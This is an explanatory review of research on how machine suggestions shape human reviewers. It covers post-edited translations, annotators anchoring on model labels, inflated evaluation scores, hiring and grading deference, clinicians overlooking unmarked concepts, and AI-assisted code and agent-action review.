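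Italian translators without highlights changed about 5% of the text, and those with highlights changed 12% to 16%. Dutch translators without highlights changed 14%, and those with highlights changed 9% to 11%, apparently because they concentrated on the highlighted words and left more of the rest alone. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may play a role. But each group without highlights had only three translators, and the researchers had balanced the groups by working speed, which is a poor guide to how readily someone makes changes. The same pattern could arise by chance if those three Italians happened to edit lightly and those three Dutch translators happened to edit heavily.

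The evidence on serious errors is clearer. The researchers had inserted 13 errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than those without. Most translators nevertheless said the highlights had not influenced their choices or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called them a distraction. Overall quality ratings hardly differed between the conditions, as expected with only 13 inserted errors among 413 passages, but in a medical text those errors could easily be the ones that matter most.

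### Students, professionals and subject experts

Students did much of the editing in these experiments, and professionals may catch errors that students miss. Yamada takes an 85% correction rate as the professional standard, based on Comparin and Mendes's 2017 study of English-Italian translations. The students' rate was 68%, but the two figures come from different texts, languages and systems, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to experience. Yamada reports that relatively many errors of meaning also survived in the 2017 study, while errors of fluency decreased.

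Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, report a more worrying result from professionals who edited a language model's output. The study used German translations of 460 English passages, one set by GPT-4 and another by a middle-ranking system from the same 2023 competition. Editing reduced major errors by 41.3% in the weaker system's translations but by only 4.3% in GPT-4's. The share of GPT-4's passages with no errors rose from 33.5% to 45.7%, so the editors did make useful corrections, but apparently more to minor errors than to major ones. These are net changes, so editors may have fixed more than 4.3% of GPT-4's major errors while introducing others.

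GPT-4's edited translations still had fewer errors than the weaker system's, so a client would be right to prefer them. But human editing did little to improve the passages that GPT-4 had translated badly. GPT-4 is now an old model, and editors of a current model's output would probably have fewer serious errors to find, but the remaining ones are unlikely to be easier to catch.

Liu and colleagues also gave editors a translation by professional translators. The editors changed 35% of its passages, compared with 68% of GPT-4's, although the human translation had been rated lower in quality. Their edits reduced its major errors by only 2.7%. The researchers suggest that editors miss errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar, but notice a machine's unfamiliar wording. If this is right, editors will probably let more errors pass as machine translations come to read more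 like human ones.

Knowledge of the subject may help editors catch errors more than skill in translating does. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared 16 language technology researchers with four people who had a background in translation or linguistics, including students and teachers. Both groups edited French machine translations of research abstracts on language technology. In the 24 translations that both groups edited, the researchers left 68 errors unchanged (a missed-error rate of about 19%) and the other group left 131 (about 37%). The researchers also edited more heavily and introduced slightly more new errors, 33 compared with 26.

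A stricter threshold could explain more editing, but the researchers caught many more errors while introducing about as many, which looks more like better sensitivity. Someone who works in a field knows which French terms colleagues use, and terminology was the most common problem in these texts. However, the comparison favours the researchers because Minder and colleagues encouraged them to edit translations of their own papers, so they already knew what the English meant. Four translators are also too few to represent a profession, particularly when one of them was responsible for every error in the most serious category.

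Differences between individuals are often larger than those between groups. In Yamada's study, students with similar training edited the same draft, and the best corrected 90% of the major errors and the worst 40%. In the 2025 experiment on highlights, whether a passage went unedited depended strongly on which professional translator was editing it. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the editing improved the text.

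The same person can also miss errors and make needless changes. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) had 20 undergraduates edit ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a short German news report on inflation. Of the 132 instances of interest they recorded, about half involved an error by ChatGPT, 21.2% were new errors that students introduced, and 28% were changes from one acceptable wording to another. All 132 came from 12 of the students. The researchers recorded nothing for the other eight and say that every change these students made was right and necessary. This is hard to interpret because the coding scheme was also supposed to record machine errors that students corrected. The researchers did not ask the eight how they had worked.

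Because of this variation, an organisation's finished translations are edited to several standards. Two adjacent passages may both be labelled "post-edited" even though one editor checked every term and the other read only the French.

### Traces of the machine in correct translations

A post-edited translation can be free of errors and still differ from what the translator would have written without a machine draft. If the machine uses a common word that fits, the editor has no reason to replace it, even if they would have chosen a different one themselves. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) uses that term for the characteristics that distinguish post-edited text from text translated from scratch.

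Toral compared post-edited translations with translations written from scratch, using three existing datasets that gave six combinations of dataset and language pair. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, was between 1% and 5% lower for post-edited text in all six comparisons, and lower again for the machine's unedited output. Toral's explanation is that machine translation tends to produce the most frequent renderings, and editors add some variety but less than they would when translating from scratch. Post-edited texts also had a smaller share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, and in most of the comparisons their sentences were closer in length to the source sentences.

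The datasets have weaknesses. In one, the people translating from scratch may have been volunteers while professionals did the post-editing. In another, the human translators worked from Czech originals, while the machines translated from versions in other languages. Toral also describes a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues in which neither student readers nor a computer program using 55 linguistic features could reliably tell post-edited news from translations done from scratch.

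Scourneau and De Faria Pires list several later studies whose findings also conflict, sometimes within a single study. They cite a 2025 study in which Schumacher found that students' post-edited texts had a less varied vocabulary and followed the source's sentence structure more closely than their translations from scratch, but the two did not differ significantly in average sentence length or in the share of content words.

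Varied vocabulary can be a sign of poor translation. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024) describes a study that found a seemingly richer vocabulary in English-Slovenian machine translations than in human ones, but much of the variety came from errors and from translating the same term inconsistently. Readers of a manual usually need the same word for the same part.

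A better test for traces of the machine is whether edited texts still resemble the drafts they came from. In Scourneau and De Faria Pires's experiment, the two GPT-5 versions had type-token ratios of 0.506 and 0.534. After six students had edited each version, the averages were 0.503 and 0.530, but the differences in sentence structure were no longer significant. The students had apparently reworked constructions that sounded too English, while the range of vocabulary in their texts still depended on which draft they had received. Liu and colleagues found that professionals' edited translations also remained most similar to others that had started from the same draft.

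## How a suggested label changes the reviewer's own judgement

A translator who isn't trying to save effort may still keep the machine's common word, because it fits and, having read it, they no longer think of the word they would have chosen. Similarly, an annotator may confirm a machine's label because they reread the text with the label in mind and came to agree, although they may also have doubted it and decided that changing it wasn't worth the work.

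### Agreeing with a label and not bothering to change it

In terms of the threshold rule, a laborious tool increases the effort needed to make a correction, while anchoring lowers the reviewer's estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong. Someone who has just read the label "hostile" beside a comment may find the comment more hostile than they otherwise would, and would then keep the label even if changing it took no effort.

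Making labels easier to edit helps only reviewers who doubt a label but leave it unchanged. Asking reviewers who have no doubts to think again may not help much either. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Haque and colleagues in which law enforcement staff stuck to the first map an algorithm gave them, even after the researchers had repeatedly suggested considering other options.

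A suggestion may make every label, right or wrong, look slightly less suspicious, or the reviewer may raise their cut-off for changing a label. Accepted and changed labels alone can't show which happened, because both produce the same rates of undercorrection and overcorrection. Experiments give better evidence when accepting a suggestion takes as much work as rejecting it, because reviewers can't then be accepting suggestions to save keystrokes.

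Some of the influence is reasonable, because a label from a model that is usually right is evidence, and a reviewer who ignored it would make more mistakes. It becomes a problem when reviewers rely on suggestions more than the model's accuracy justifies, and they often have little idea how accurate the model is.

### Why subjective labels are the most exposed

An annotator who sees St Petersburg given as the capital of Russia can check it against what they already know. But most people have to work out whether a comment is uncivil, or which of 20 themes a remark belongs to. If they see a suggested label first, it only has to be plausible for them to accept it.

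Suppose a New Yorker says they got vaccinated after seeing how many of their neighbours had fallen ill. One annotator might reasonably tag this as "not wanting to get the virus" and another as "basing decisions on data". If the screen already shows "basing decisions on data" as the suggested tag, an annotator who would have picked the other one has no obvious reason to object.

Small things can change such labels even when no machine suggests one. In an experiment on labelling hate speech, Beck found that annotators' behaviour depended significantly on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two, and on the annotators' first language.

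Annotators can also disagree because their guidelines are unclear about what to label. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, attributes low agreement partly to sentences with several plausible readings and partly to the design of the task, whose guidelines did not make clear whether to count implied evaluations as well as explicit ones. Annotators can fill a gap like this by inferring the missing rule from the model's labels. The model's reading then becomes the working definition without anyone having chosen it.

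### Tagging conversations about vaccines

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect on subjective labels with 410 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. (In the abstract of the conference version, Schroeder and colleagues give the number as 350.) The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations held in New York in 2022 about vaccine decisions and community support during the pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 tags under seven broad themes. Annotators could give an excerpt any tags that applied, or none. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one:

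- The control group saw no suggestions.
- One group saw GPT-4's tags listed under the excerpt after the words "Suggested tags".
- Another saw the same list introduced as "Suggested tags from AI".
- For the last group, the form itself already had GPT-4's tags highlighted.

The researchers then counted how many of GPT-4's tags the human annotators had also applied. The total depends on how many of the five annotators must apply a tag for it to count as a match.

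| Annotators who applied the tag | Share of GPT-4's tags, no suggestions | Share of GPT-4's tags, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions, and the 38% comes from the group with highlighted tags. The figures leave out any tag that all five annotators applied but GPT-4 did not suggest, so they don't measure agreement among the annotators in general.

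Saved clicks can't explain most of the rise. In the two groups that saw a list, the form started empty, so annotators had to select GPT-4's tags themselves. For more than 80% of the tags, a majority still did. Telling people that the tags came from AI made little difference. Highlighting did affect how often annotators were unanimous, so the design of the form seems to add to the effect of the suggestion.

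The annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions, 78 or 79 seconds with a list and 66 seconds with highlighted tags. However, everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the additional time. The timings therefore don't rule out that some people copied the list and thought less about the excerpt.

Other results suggest that annotators really did come to agree with the suggestions. Those who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community. They were no more likely to fail the comprehension checks, which about 12% of answers failed overall. They rated the suggestions 1.24 on average, on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2 (helpful or accurate overall). Annotators who doubted the suggestions but didn't bother to change them would probably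 not have felt more confident in their answers. A manager therefore can't find the affected labels by asking annotators which ones they feel unsure about.

The effect appeared with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, as well as with GPT-4. When other annotators saw a list of Llama's tags, a majority applied 65% of them. All the annotators were crowdworkers with no connection to the conversations, and Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists or community members might hold to their own readings more firmly.

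### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Organisations often use people's labels as an answer key for measuring how well a model does. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's tags that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key's tags that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

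If a model applies a tag to ten excerpts, the answer key has it on eight, and six excerpts are in both sets, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 0.67. A perfect match would give an F1 of 1.

Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against the majority labels of the control group and got an average F1 of 0.47. The same tags scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's list. GPT-4 had labelled each excerpt only once, so only the human labels differed between the two scores. Llama's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the reference labels came from people who had seen Llama's tags.

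The inflation varied considerably between tags. For "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model may apply the tag differently from people, and that people who see its suggestions adopt its interpretation. For discussion of life after the pandemic, where people and the model already largely agreed, the score was 0.81 both times. Assisted labels can therefore inflate a model's score most on the tags where it most needs checking.

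Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should knowingly evaluate a model on labels it has influenced. But a company may do this if it has people review a model's labels, stores the result as "human-labelled" data and later uses it for testing. Testing a different model is probably only a partial remedy. Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers used GPT-4's tags as the answer key, compared with 0.44 against the control group's labels. The two models' labels resembled each other more than either model's resembled the people's, so labels that GPT-4 has influenced would probably favour Llama too.

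The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. In the control group's majority labels, "basing decisions on data" appeared four times and was the rarest of the personal reasons people gave for their vaccine decisions. When reviewers could see GPT-4's list, that label appeared 19 times and tied for second place. Although people had approved both sets of labels, a health department planning a campaign could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from them about whether to lead with statistics.

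### The same annotators with and without suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues compared different groups of people, whereas *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the same annotators with and without suggested labels. The annotators labelled English social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought made things better or worse. They worked alone in the first round, then in the second reviewed labels that a language model had already filled in.

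Annotators agreed much more in the second round, when they saw the model's suggested labels. The mix of labels also changed significantly, as did which labels appeared together. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, which makes it less likely that the second batch of comments was simply different. Practice is harder to rule out, because the unassisted round came first and annotators may agree more on a second batch anyway. Having half of them start with the suggestions would have controlled for this.

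Choi and colleagues had found a similar pattern among experts two years earlier. They asked four specialists in international policy to analyse interviews about AI policy in India, starting with a list of topics. Two experts worked without help, found 14 and 21 topics, and combined them into a list of 27. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and ended with a combined list of 12. They had mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own.

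All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which took up only about 6% of the material but which the experts insisted on keeping. The pair who had worked unaided considered all five important. If everyone had started from GPT-4's list, these topics might well have been left out without anyone making an identifiable mistake.

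For the second job, each expert assigned topics to one transcript alone and to another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.44 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and every transcript. Excluding one expert who was interrupted, they also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

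Such a large gain in speed makes it harder to tell whether the experts had come to agree with the suggestions or were reading them less carefully. The researchers had asked them to think aloud, and according to the notes, those drawing up topics with GPT-4's help questioned its broad labels at first, then grew more comfortable with them and found that they matched much of their own thinking. This suggests agreement more than carelessness, though people can grow more comfortable with suggestions without accepting a larger share of them. The study included only four experts, so it is weak evidence about experts in general, but it does make it unlikely that only inexperienced crowdworkers are affected.

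### When the label is a verdict on a person

Some machine labels are judgements of people, such as job applicants or pupils. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment from the University of Washington and Indiana University in which 528 people chose candidates for interview with recommendations from a simulated AI. Each round presented a job and five résumés. Two were from qualified White men, two from equally qualified men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one from a plainly unsuitable candidate. Participants had four minutes to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

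In the most biased rounds, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the estimated share of rounds in which participants chose two White candidates and one other.

| AI's recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Both candidates from the other group | 9% | 14% |

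Participants followed the AI about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones, whichever group it favoured. When the AI's bias was milder, they favoured the same group at almost the same rate as it did. For high-status jobs, for example, an AI that favoured White candidates about 74% of the time led participants to favour them 75% of the time.

The candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who used the AI's recommendation to break a tie did nothing unreasonable in that round. The discrimination appears only across many rounds, and a reviewer checking a single shortlist would have found no error to correct. This is an extreme case of a task with several acceptable answers, and the AI's recommendations decided almost every choice.

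Disapproving of the AI did not reliably protect people from its influence. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor still chose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs about 45 percentage points less often when the AI recommended only the other group than when it recommended nobody. Wilson and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, and participants gave the ratings only after making their choices. Still, it suggests that people can follow an AI's recommendations even when they think poorly of them, so their stated opinion of the AI is a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

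The hiring experiment had no single right answer, but Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a task with a fairly clear one. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, with its five answers already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the pupil deserved 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the pupil deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers also varied at random whether the mark supposedly came from a colleague or an AI. Teachers then entered the mark they thought right. Typing an 8 takes no more work than typing a 5, so the effort of making a correction had very little effect on their answers.

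Teachers let overly harsh marks through more often when they thought an AI had proposed them than when they thought a colleague had. When the proposed mark was too low, teachers' own marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from an AI, and 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, which is the basis for their headline figure of 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the source made no significant difference.

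Teachers still did not correct lenient marks well. Their final marks were further from the fair ones when the proposed mark was lenient than when it was harsh. In the lenient case they were off by 1.93 points for a colleague's mark and 1.81 for an AI's. Many teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10. Calling the source an AI made the harsh error somewhat worse, but teachers left a good part of the three-point error in place for both sources, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show how many would have given the fair mark without one.

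The researchers' explanation is that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. Consistent with this, teachers who thought the grader more able left more of the harsh error in place. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it more able. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been partly justifying that choice.

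There is some evidence that subjective fields are more exposed. Humanities teachers showed clear extra deference to harsh AI marks, at 0.53 points, while the effect among science and mathematics teachers was small and not statistically significant. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about differences between subgroups. Because every teacher had the same kind of checklist, the difference probably reflects their marking habits more than ambiguity in this exercise.

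### Why agreement between annotators misleads

Five people may apply the same tag because of something in the text or because of the suggestion they all saw, and a measure of agreement can't show which.

A majority vote can amplify the effect of a suggested label. Suppose that half of all annotators working alone would give an excerpt a certain tag, and that 80% do so once the model suggests it. If they otherwise judge independently, a majority of five applies the tag 94% of the time instead of 50%, and all five apply it 33% of the time instead of 3%. Voting removes random individual mistakes, but it amplifies a bias that all the annotators share. If the suggestion is wrong, adding more annotators who see it makes the wrong tag look more certain.

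The suggested tag may be correct. Perhaps half of the annotators miss it when they work alone because they have 20 tags to keep in mind. The suggestion would then remind them, most of them would see that it fits, and the labels would improve. The numbers would be the same as if the tag were wrong. A model that labels uncivil comments may, for instance, recognise a political insult that people overlook, even if it misses sarcasm that they catch easily. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* that models are useful assistants to annotators even though they are not good annotators on their own.

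Schroeder and colleagues' results allow for this explanation. The control group's labels came from crowdworkers who had shown only low to medium agreement in a trial run, so they are not a very reliable standard. Some of the 15 additional mentions of basing decisions on data could be real ones that the control group missed. The researchers' conclusion that assisted labels move towards the model's is well supported, but it doesn't follow that the labels became worse.

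Varying the suggestions can help show whether they work as reminders or as anchors. If they work as reminders, annotators should accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. If they work as anchors, annotators should accept many of both. The hiring experiment comes close to this test. It sometimes reversed the AI's preference, and people followed it about as closely in either direction, so the suggestions can't have improved their choices in both cases. The teachers' task had a known fair mark, and the suggested mark pulled teachers away from it by design, but we can't tell how far because there was no comparison group that saw no mark.

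For the vaccine conversations, a fairly direct test would use the excerpts on which GPT-4 and Llama disagreed. If suggestions mainly reminded people of tags they had overlooked, the two assisted groups should have labelled those excerpts similarly, each accepting its own model's good suggestions and rejecting the rest. If each group instead followed its own model, anchoring is the better explanation. Schroeder and colleagues have released their annotations, so other researchers could run this test.

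New judges could also compare assisted and blind labels without knowing which are which. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* recommends that annotators of evaluative language mark the words that justify each label. This would help the judges check whether the marked words support the label. An anchored annotator may still find a phrase to fit almost any suggestion, so the judges would need to see the text before seeing the label.

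In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a small study of video labelling, 18 annotators marked where events began and ended and whether they were normal or abnormal, with and without machine-proposed labels. Assistance cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with one another, but their labels matched a human consensus about as well as they did without it. For this task, that is evidence against the hopeful explanation that agreement rises because labels improve, although the consensus may be a doubtful standard when footage is ambiguous.

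Accuracy is the wrong test for some labels. If 40% of readers find a comment hateful and 60% don't, a researcher may want to record that split. A suggested label that leads nearly everyone to the same answer destroys this information, even when the answer is defensible. The relevant test is whether assisted labels vary as much as those from similar people who label the same comments without seeing a suggestion.

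## How suggestions draw attention away from what the machine missed

A machine's suggestions can also affect where a reviewer looks. A reviewer given a page with ten words highlighted as possible errors will probably read those words more closely than the rest, as the Dutch translators with highlights apparently did. If the machine missed an eleventh error, nothing draws attention to it, so the reviewer can judge all ten highlighted words correctly and still leave a serious mistake on the page.

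The undercorrection rate doesn't count what the machine missed when the machine's outputs are separate marks or comments, because reviewers have no output to accept where the machine marked nothing. A company could therefore find that its reviewers rarely accept wrong labels and still not know that they have mostly stopped looking for missing ones. To find out, it would need to list everything that belongs in the record and compare how much of that list reviewers cover with and without suggestions.

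### Clinicians labelling medical notes

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues made this comparison in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) with 18 clinicians, most of them third- or fourth-year medical students. The participants had to find every medical concept in a set of hospital notes and link each one to an entry in a standard vocabulary of more than 400,000. A typical sentence is "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc". The annotator has to recognise that "carbo" is the drug carboplatin and that "dc" means stopping the drug, not discharging the patient.

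For most participants, the software had already marked and labelled 76% of the concepts, and about 15% of these labels were wrong. Participants could accept, change or delete each suggestion, and they judged the suggestions fairly well. They accepted over 99% of the correct labels, and most accepted only 10% to 20% of the wrong ones, though one accepted 58%.

Participants with suggestions did less well on the remaining 24% of concepts, which they had to find themselves. The median participant with suggestions marked 58% of these, compared with 74% for the median participant without them. The gap was widest for terms of several words. Everyone without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the right ventricle of the heart, but fewer than half of those with suggestions did. The software suggested only exact matches with the vocabulary, so it may already have marked "thrombus" alone, which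 would make the phrase look finished.

Only three people worked without suggestions, so the comparison between groups is weak. Better evidence comes from comparing participants with their own earlier work, since all of them had already labelled other notes without suggestions. On comparable concepts, coverage fell by an average of 12% among people who then received suggestions and rose by 4% among those who did not. Only one person found more of these concepts with suggestions than before.

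Participants didn't notice the change, and all of them said the pre-filled marks made the remaining concepts easier to find. One who reported double-checking for unmarked parts found 37% of the concepts the machine missed, down from 63%. The size of the drop was unrelated to how accurate people had been earlier, so choosing the best annotators would not have prevented it.

An earlier stage of the study shows that people also search less where they expect the software to succeed. Participants chose the passages themselves, and some saw a list of ten possible labels for each. When the software had no good label for a difficult term, they searched the vocabulary about 82% to 85% of the time. For one group, Levy and colleagues removed the right label from some lists that would normally have contained it. That group searched in only 73% of these cases and correctly labelled an average of 53% of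 the terms. The other groups, including one that had no lists, labelled 76% correctly.

### When suggestions still improve coverage

Participants with pre-filled marks caught fewer of the concepts the software had missed, but they covered slightly more concepts overall. If we treat the medians as averages, someone without suggestions would miss about 15 concepts in a note with 100, including 6 of the 24 that the software had not marked. Someone with suggestions would miss about 11, but 10 of them would be among those 24.

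Suggestions improve total coverage if they supply more items than the reviewer stops finding. In this study, they raised coverage of the marked concepts by about 10 percentage points and lowered coverage of the others by 16. At those rates, total coverage would fall if the software marked less than about 62% of the concepts. (The rates might not stay the same, since people would perhaps search harder if they saw fewer marks.)

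People working without suggestions can miss a lot, so suggestions can help. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what short texts revealed about the people who wrote them. Their labels were nearly always right, but for many categories they found only about half of the cases. A language model caught some that they had missed, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian". *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) studied a task in which annotators marked the roles that parts of a sentence play in the situation it describes. It reports that checking a machine's labels gave better coverage than working without them, but was not noticeably faster.

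Missing items may be hard to notice even for a reviewer that never gets tired. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models reviewed answer lists after researchers had either added two wrong entries or removed two right ones. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, picked out 71% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% of the missing ones. A larger model narrowed the gap only by proposing many unsupported additions. People may behave differently, but the difficulty seems partly inherent in the task, because a reviewer can judge a listed entry by looking at it but has to think of a missing one themselves.

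### Code reviews that start from an AI's comments

Code review has the same structure when an AI comments on the code first, because its comments cover some problems and miss others. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) reports a controlled experiment on this with 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues, including a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16, in 12 small programs. They asked each developer to review three different programs, one in each of three conditions, though not everyone finished all three. Developers had only the code in one condition, started from a GPT-4 review in another, and started from a review listing every planted issue in the other. The researchers had written the complete review themselves but told participants that a machine had generated it. The analysis covers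 72 reviews, 24 in each condition.

| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, so their final reviews were longer. But they found no more of the planted issues, which two outside developers had rated as more severe than the additional ones. The supplied reviews saved no time, even when they were complete, because developers still had to read the comments and check them against the code. (The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the reviews slowed people down either.)

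Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, interpret the increase in low-severity issues as a sign that automated support can draw attention towards easier problems. The increase alone is weak evidence, because GPT-4 wrote many of the minor comments, and a developer may keep a harmless comment because deleting it isn't worth the trouble.

Each developer's review covered about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it, but the reviews overlapped more. For one program, three developers working without GPT-4 raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented. Three who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such issues. Teams that assign several reviewers hope they will notice different things, but reviewers do this less when they all start from the same list.

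The results for the planted issues also suggest narrowed attention, though less clearly. GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of these issues. If developers given these reviews had searched as well as those working alone, and their finds had been unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have found half of the remaining 58%, bringing the final reviews to about 71%. The actual figure was 50%. Developers may have looked mainly where GPT-4 had commented, or GPT-4 and people may tend to find the same easy issues, in which case a full search would have added little. Checking how often developers working alone found the issues that GPT-4 missed would help to separate these explanations.

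Developers still looked for issues themselves, adding an average of nearly five to GPT-4's list. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the estimate for planted issues is imprecise. In the researchers' regression, GPT-4's review could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds of finding one.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether an existing comment about a bug makes the next reviewer overlook bugs of other types. It found that comments did not have this effect and instead reminded reviewers of kinds of bug they would otherwise have missed. These comments came from other reviewers, and a reader has little reason to treat one remark from a colleague as a complete list of problems. A long review from a machine that has apparently read the whole program may give a stronger impression that the search is finished,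 but neither experiment tested this directly.

Current AI reviewers catch far more bugs than GPT-4 did, so a developer who added nothing to their reviews would miss much less than one who relied on GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested current reviewers on bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. In open-source code, the best system's top five comments identified 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier.

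However, the remaining misses follow a pattern. The systems did worse on large, varied changes and on bugs that require knowledge of code elsewhere in the project, and their performance fell sharply on one company's private code. A reviewer who looks only at the commented lines is unlikely to catch a bug that depends on another file. Yang and colleagues tested the systems without human reviewers, so their results don't show whether people now search uncommented code more or less than before.

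### A review bot at an appliance company

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied a review bot at the appliance maker Beko, using 4,335 pull requests (proposals to merge changes) from three projects. The bot reviewed 1,568 of them, leaving an average of 3.65 comments on each, while human reviewers left 0.28. The developers who proposed the changes recorded what they did with 1,408 of the bot's comments. They marked 73.8% as resolved and did not act on the other 26.2%.

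These figures show how developers handled the bot's comments, but they provide little information about problems the bot missed. One developer warned in a survey that reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it", though nobody in the study admitted to assuming this.

The number of human comments gives some indirect evidence. Across the three projects, human comments per pull request hardly changed after the bot's introduction, going from 0.31 to 0.28. In one project, though, they fell from 0.37 to 0.08, and the average time to close a pull request halved to about three hours. Reviewers there may have left the job to the bot, or the bot may have removed the problems that people used to comment on. In another project, human comments doubled. Cihan and colleagues compared periods before and after the bot's arrival, so other changes in the projects could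 explain either result.

### Checking the code but not the agent's actions

Besides writing code for a person to check, a coding agent may ask for permission to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service. Some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code. For example, a developer could approve a request to read a file of passwords and then find nothing wrong with the agent's code.

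*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they check an agent's code and its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The survey is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but it shows that being careful with code does not guarantee being careful with actions.

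Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to files were less likely to approve certain risky actions without close review, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. However, 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained both the awareness and the approvals.

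The survey shows that a team can't infer from thorough code reviews that someone has also checked what the agent did. It doesn't show that reviewing code takes attention away from the agent's actions. The developers volunteered through social media and a paid survey site and described their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### More code to review and comments that people ignore

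AI-written code also leaves reviewers with less attention. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed survey responses from 2,590. In the survey, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Over the same period, 60% said that overly large changes had become more common, and 13% said they had become less common. About a third of respondents said that they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time.

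Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a theory of these pressures from blog posts and online discussions. They propose that reviews become shallower when the load is heavier and when polished AI code looks safe. The theory is based on opinions and still needs testing. In their own data from public projects, unreviewed merges became less common. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. However, other research finds that individual reviewers approve agents' requests more readily over the months.

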